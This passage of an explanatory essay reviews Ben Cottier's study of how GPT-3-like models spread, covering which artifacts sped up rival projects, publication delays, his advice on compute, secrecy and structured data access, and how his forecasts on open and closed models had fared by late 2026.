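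Cottier quoted a graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 as saying that, with Megatron-LM and enough money, a high school student could do it. He thought much the same now applied to GPT-3. People who had used such tools on larger models were less enthusiastic. Sid Black of EleutherAI told Cottier that Megatron-LM was "really fast", but that it and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, were frustrating and time-consuming to adapt. Leahy told Shevlane that the engineering was manageable with "five to 10 good engineers".

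Megatron-LM was widely used, but its users may not have depended on it. Google and DeepMind trained their models with other software, much of it Google's own, and PanGu-alpha's developers used a Chinese system called MindSpore. A large company could probably have written what it needed. Still, Meta and AI21 Labs chose Megatron-LM, which suggests that it saved work even for teams with experienced engineers.

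### What each artifact was worth

Cottier also estimated the effect of particular decisions to publish or withhold. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the model and how much its weights change at each step.

| Artifact | Estimated effect | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters (published) | Saved 8% of the compute for a copy | 1 to 20% |
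| GPT-3's hyperparameters (published) | Saved EleutherAI two weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (withheld) | Would have saved EleutherAI two months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (withheld) | Would have saved Meta two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them (unavailable) | Cost EleutherAI four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM (released) | Would speed up progress on specific tasks by half a month | 0 to 2 months |

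Cottier based the 8% on guesses. He first supposed that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's compute, but a researcher at an industry lab told him it was perhaps 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%. He then halved this because developers could have borrowed settings from other published models if OpenAI had kept its own secret. For a project like OPT-175B, the saving would be about $440,000.

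Cottier had less evidence for his estimates of time. Rethink Priorities' version of the study gives one month, not two weeks, for the time EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's hyperparameters. He based the two-month estimate for training code on EleutherAI's having worked on its own code for more than a year, mostly with part-time contributors. Meta had more engineers and logged only about 11 weeks of work on OPT-175B, so it had less time to save.

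The estimate for data is based on EleutherAI's experience with the Pile, a large text collection that the group's members assembled without funding. Removing duplicates alone took several days, and Cottier guessed that the whole process took at least ten times as long. EleutherAI then published the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. This may have saved Meta more than a week, so one of the world's largest companies could also benefit from a volunteer group's work through the cascade.

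Cottier was inconsistent about which artifacts mattered most. He scored tools above published details in his cascade, but wrote elsewhere that code had less effect than details of the method. These claims are compatible if they concern what developers actually released, since general tools such as Megatron-LM were available early, while the training code for particular models usually came late or not at all. But his figures imply that EleutherAI would have gained more from GPT-3's code than it did from the model's hyperparameters.

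Cottier thought that releasing weights helped people use and study existing models more than it helped anyone build better ones. He estimated that access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would at least double the amount of relevant research, because more people could test prompts or retrain the models for particular tasks. Google and DeepMind already had stronger models by then, and another model's weights would not have given them more chips or engineers. He was also 90% confident that the late release of training code would bring forward a leading developer's future models by no more than a month.

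### Delay as a way to slow diffusion

A developer can also slow diffusion by publishing later. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. He allowed three months for testing and writing, which left a deliberate delay of about four months. DeepMind published its Gopher paper 12 months after training ended, so the same allowance gives a deliberate delay of nine months.

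Three months may be too short a baseline. Meta took about four months to publish OPT-175B after training it, even though it wanted other researchers to have the model. With a four-month baseline, the delays would be three months for GPT-3 and eight for Gopher.

The evidence for OpenAI's motive is fairly direct, but it comes from one anonymous employee, identified as Cameron. He told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, but added, "But it's months, it doesn't really count." The wait was also stressful because a rival might publish first. Cottier thought OpenAI might have published earlier than it needed to, to stay ahead, but he lacked the evidence to be confident.

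Cameron said GPT-3's compute requirements gave OpenAI a "tiny" lead of "a year, at best". HyperCLOVA was announced about a year after GPT-3, though DeepMind had privately caught up sooner.

DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less certain. Irving told Cottier that the lab had withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier only speculated that it delayed the paper for the same reason. An employee of an industry lab also told him that Google had probably held back the PaLM paper for a couple of months, but Cottier did not learn why.

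Cottier thought the delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher had both probably slowed diffusion significantly, but he didn't estimate precisely by how much. The case is stronger for GPT-3. If other leading labs needed to see that scaling worked, the four-month delay could have held them back by up to that long. By the time DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, several companies had already announced GPT-3-like models. Delaying Gopher could still have kept useful training methods from them, but it could no longer hide that such models were worth building.

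## What did he recommend, and how have his advice and forecasts fared?

Cottier advised people who want to reduce the risks of transformative AI to slow the spread of advanced AI, first by limiting access to compute. He also wanted leading developers to disclose fewer key insights, keep large new datasets to themselves and guard their work better. He thought these proposals were probably worth carrying out, but only after further study. His forecasts that leading developers would become more secretive have held up well. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have lagged behind the leading models by less than GPT-3's history suggested.

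### The advice

In the summary published by Rethink Priorities, Cottier named four goals. He wanted transformative AI to arrive later, fewer developers to be close to building it, and the more responsible ones to have a larger lead. Because this would concentrate power, he also wanted outsiders to scrutinise the leaders and do some of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

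He put compute first because he expected it to remain crucial to AI progress and thought it was the easiest input to govern. But he made no proposals about it, since other researchers had already covered the subject. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes the main options governments have, which are to track who has compute, subsidise or restrict access to it, or build controls into the chips.

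Cottier's own proposals concerned algorithms and data. He wanted policy staff at AI labs to start private talks with top developers about the risks of disclosing key insights. He thought Google mattered most, because it had the most resources and had been less consistent than OpenAI and DeepMind about what it published. He guessed that well-prepared talks had a 20% chance (90% CI: 1 to 50%) of leading top developers to publish, each year, one fewer insight as important as the Chinchilla scaling law.

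He suggested structured access to datasets, in which the owner of a dataset lets others train models on it without giving them a copy. He knew of no earlier proposal of this kind. He also endorsed structured access to the most advanced models for strong enough research or commercial uses.

Cottier asked developers to check whether they were really in a race to publish. A developer may want to publish first to set a responsible example, but Cottier thought the harm from speeding up AI progress could outweigh that benefit. He also wanted developers to think as carefully about how much attention they drew to a result as about what to publish.

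He also thought top developers should spend more on security, though he had not studied the costs and benefits. Events soon supported his concern. In February 2023, two months after the study came out, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within two weeks the weights leaked online. Meta had reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. So the leak gave the public a better model than OPT-175B, by a route Cottier had left out of his study.

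### How he ranked the artifacts

Cottier ranked the potential harm from publishing each kind of artifact in this order: algorithmic insights, training data, trained models, software tools and training code.

His case studies support only part of this ranking. He had judged that open-source tools did the most to drive the diffusion cascade, yet he ranked them fourth. He ranked data second, although he had found that developers could collect it fairly cheaply. Data's high rank makes more sense as a precaution, since he suggested preparing structured access to datasets in case data became scarcer.

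The ranking also depends on which danger matters most. Cottier worried mainly about power-seeking AI, so he prioritized insights that could help leading developers build it sooner. Someone more worried about terrorists would have reason to put trained models first, because a small group can run a finished model but could not afford to train one.

Cottier's list of follow-up research shows how little he had tested the proposals. He recommended at least a week of full-time work on whether dataset owners would cooperate, two days on whether structured access to data was technically feasible, and two days on whether users would accept it. He also suggested three days on how labs review their publications and three on their security. That adds up to about three working weeks, compared with the roughly 500 hours he had spent on the study.

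### The case for openness

Cottier acknowledged in his conclusion for Rethink Priorities that diffusion can help groups with fewer resources scrutinise leading developers and support alignment research outside the big companies. But more people were working on making AI more capable than on scrutiny or safety, so he guessed that diffusion would speed up capabilities progress overall. He also had an intuition that AI would help attackers more than defenders.

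Cottier admitted that he had no thoroughly reasoned conclusion about whether the benefits of diffusion outweighed its harms. His findings therefore show how someone might slow diffusion, but they give much less reason to think that slowing it would be good. He did not want to stop diffusion altogether, and he favoured spreading artifacts that make AI development more responsible without adding much risk, such as tools that help developers deploy models safely.

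Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, weighed the benefits of open release more fully, considering the arguments that it lets outsiders evaluate a model, speeds up useful research, and spreads control over AI among more people. They concluded that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

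Seger and colleagues feared that such models could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that open release would probably help attackers more than defenders. Users can remove a model's safeguards or retrain it for harmful purposes. The developer can't undo the release, and nobody can make users install a safer version. Seger and colleagues thought that gradual release and special access for researchers and auditors could provide some of the same benefits with less risk.

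Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that decision-makers know too little about the effects of different kinds of model access to govern them responsibly. An API, for example, may prevent some misuse, but it also prevents outside researchers from examining a model's weights.

Seger and colleagues also warned that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. That warning applies to the private talks Cottier recommended, because an agreement among leading companies to disclose less might reduce the risk to the public but would also protect those companies from competitors.

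### Why closed models led to open ones

Developers had commercial as well as ethical reasons for their release decisions. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google withheld its language models, and that her managers were "genuinely worried" about such models falling into the wrong hands. AI21 Labs, which sold access to its models, withheld the weights of Jurassic-1-Jumbo but let anyone try the model for free. NVIDIA released its Megatron training code, which encouraged people to buy its chips, but not the weights of the model it had trained with that code.

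Cottier also found that secrecy provoked some developers to be more open. Meta's researchers complained in the OPT-175B paper that restricted access had "limited researchers' ability to study how and why these large language models work". The BigScience collaboration said it was releasing BLOOM so that a few industrial labs would no longer be the only ones with full access to such models. EleutherAI wanted to make safety research on large models easier.

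This creates a problem for his advice. If leading developers withhold more, they may motivate others to build and release substitutes, whose use the leaders cannot control. Cottier expected this reaction to continue for at least five years, but he did not estimate how much of the benefit of secrecy it would cancel.

In GPT-3's case, secrecy still delayed access by nearly two years. The reaction is a stronger objection to secrecy when open developers can catch up within months, because secrecy then delays access much less.

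### Reception

Rethink Priorities also shared the study on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. On the Effective Altruism Forum, comments on the summary were mostly about its history of GPT-3-like models, not its advice. One reader asked how much GPT-3 had sped up rival projects, reasoning that this would be a better measure of the effect of publishing than how long those projects took. Cottier pointed to his six-month estimate and stressed how uncertain it was.

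Another reader guessed that the AI company Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, because it employed people who had built GPT-3. If so, GPT-3 also spread when staff changed employers. Cottier's list doesn't include that route, and a developer can't prevent it by withholding papers or weights.

Seger and colleagues thanked Cottier for his feedback, and one of them, Michael Aird, had managed Cottier's project at Rethink Priorities. But they cited only one work by Cottier, a later article on training costs for the research group Epoch AI. Their similar conclusions are therefore weak evidence that the diffusion study influenced them.

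Cottier continued to work on related questions at Epoch AI, including in the 2024 study of training costs. That same year, in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, he and three colleagues measured how long open models took to match closed ones. This measurement directly tests one of his forecasts.

### The forecasts

Cottier made the forecasts below in late 2022. He gave no probability for the last one.

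| Forecast | Confidence | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three developers publish less openly than in 2022 | 70% | Right so far |
| Google releases fewer of its best language models | 65% | Right so far |
| Until late 2027, some developer stays within a year of the leaders and spreads its models on purpose | 70% | True now, but borderline in 2024 |
| Groups with fewer resources remain frustrated, because leaders are more than two years ahead of others | 80% | Too vague to score as a whole |
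| About 20 more developers build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 | None given | About right or too low |

Cottier predicted that competition and safety concerns would both push developers towards secrecy. All the developers in his case studies had published their training methods, model designs and hyperparameters. In March 2023, however, OpenAI left the model's size, training compute and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

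Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its two main AI labs, also became more restrictive about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI.

However, Cottier was predicting that an existing trend would continue. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, DeepMind and OpenAI had begun around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts, and that most of their comments were about appearances. Cottier had wanted developers to review publications for the harm they might cause, and had predicted that greater secrecy would not by itself lead to good publication decisions.

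Google has not released the weights of its leading Gemini models, as Cottier forecast. It has released the weights of smaller models, called Gemma, so the forecast is right only because he limited it to Google's best models. OpenAI similarly released the weights of two models called gpt-oss in 2025 but kept its strongest models closed.

**Open models close to the frontier.** In the 2024 paper *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, Cottier and his colleagues estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones, with a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. Whether any open developer met his one-year limit therefore also depended on the benchmark. A year later, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months.

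Several developers were still releasing large models on purpose in late 2026. The Next Web reported one such release, by the French company Mistral, in "Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model" (October 2026). On December 1, Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo. "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

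The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. The Rundown AI reported that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests. In 2022, Cottier named Meta as one developer that might keep releasing strong models. The forecast runs for another year and doesn't depend on any one company.

Cottier thought leading developers would stay more than two years ahead of others in the ability to produce the best models. He therefore gave an 80% chance that groups with fewer resources would remain frustrated by their lack of access. Open models have recently lagged by much less than two years. But he did not say which developers belonged on each side of the gap, and a university or volunteer group could still be years behind in what it can train. Such a group can now download a strong model that someone else has built, which is a different kind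 of access from being able to train one.

Cottier predicted that 20 more developers would build a GPT-3 equivalent within two years. About ten had built one by August 2022. He reasoned that the Chinchilla scaling law had made building one three times cheaper, and guessed that ten times as many developers could therefore do it. That gave him a figure of 100 more, which he cut to 20 because skilled engineers were scarce.

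At least seven newcomers published models whose size and training data put them above Cottier's threshold of 1E+23 FLOP: Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Baichuan in China, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and MosaicML and Bloomberg in the United States. Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral disclosed less about their training but sold models stronger than GPT-3. These ten make up half of his figure. In April 2024 Epoch AI counted 81 AI models of all kinds above the same threshold, so there were probably at least ten more new developers of language models.

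A count based on compute also misses some developers that caught up with GPT-3. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens, using about 7.8E+22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks but is too small to meet Cottier's definition. Its performance also suggests that his estimate of a threefold saving was closer to what developers achieved than the corrected scaling law implied, although better data may also have helped Meta.

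### Was he right to put compute first?

In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave evidence for putting more weight on algorithms. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 1E+26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which shows how much less outsiders know about leading models than they did in 2020.

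In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a developer would need only a thirty-sixth of the compute to reach the same level of ability. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore hold developers back less each year, while secrecy about algorithms would matter more.

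Cottier anticipated this possibility. He wrote that if training became cheap while leading models stayed closed, security and decisions about publishing insights would matter more, and limiting diffusion would be harder overall. This supports his ranking of algorithmic insights as the most harmful artifacts to publish. It also makes the private talks and security measures, which he treated as secondary, more relevant than they were in 2022.

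But compute still matters. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3's did, and developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains how both claims can be true. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of ability, but each developer can also achieve more with the compute it already has. Those with the most compute can therefore reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. Governments that restrict compute may preserve a leader's advantage, but they will find it much harder to stop other developers from reaching any particular capability.
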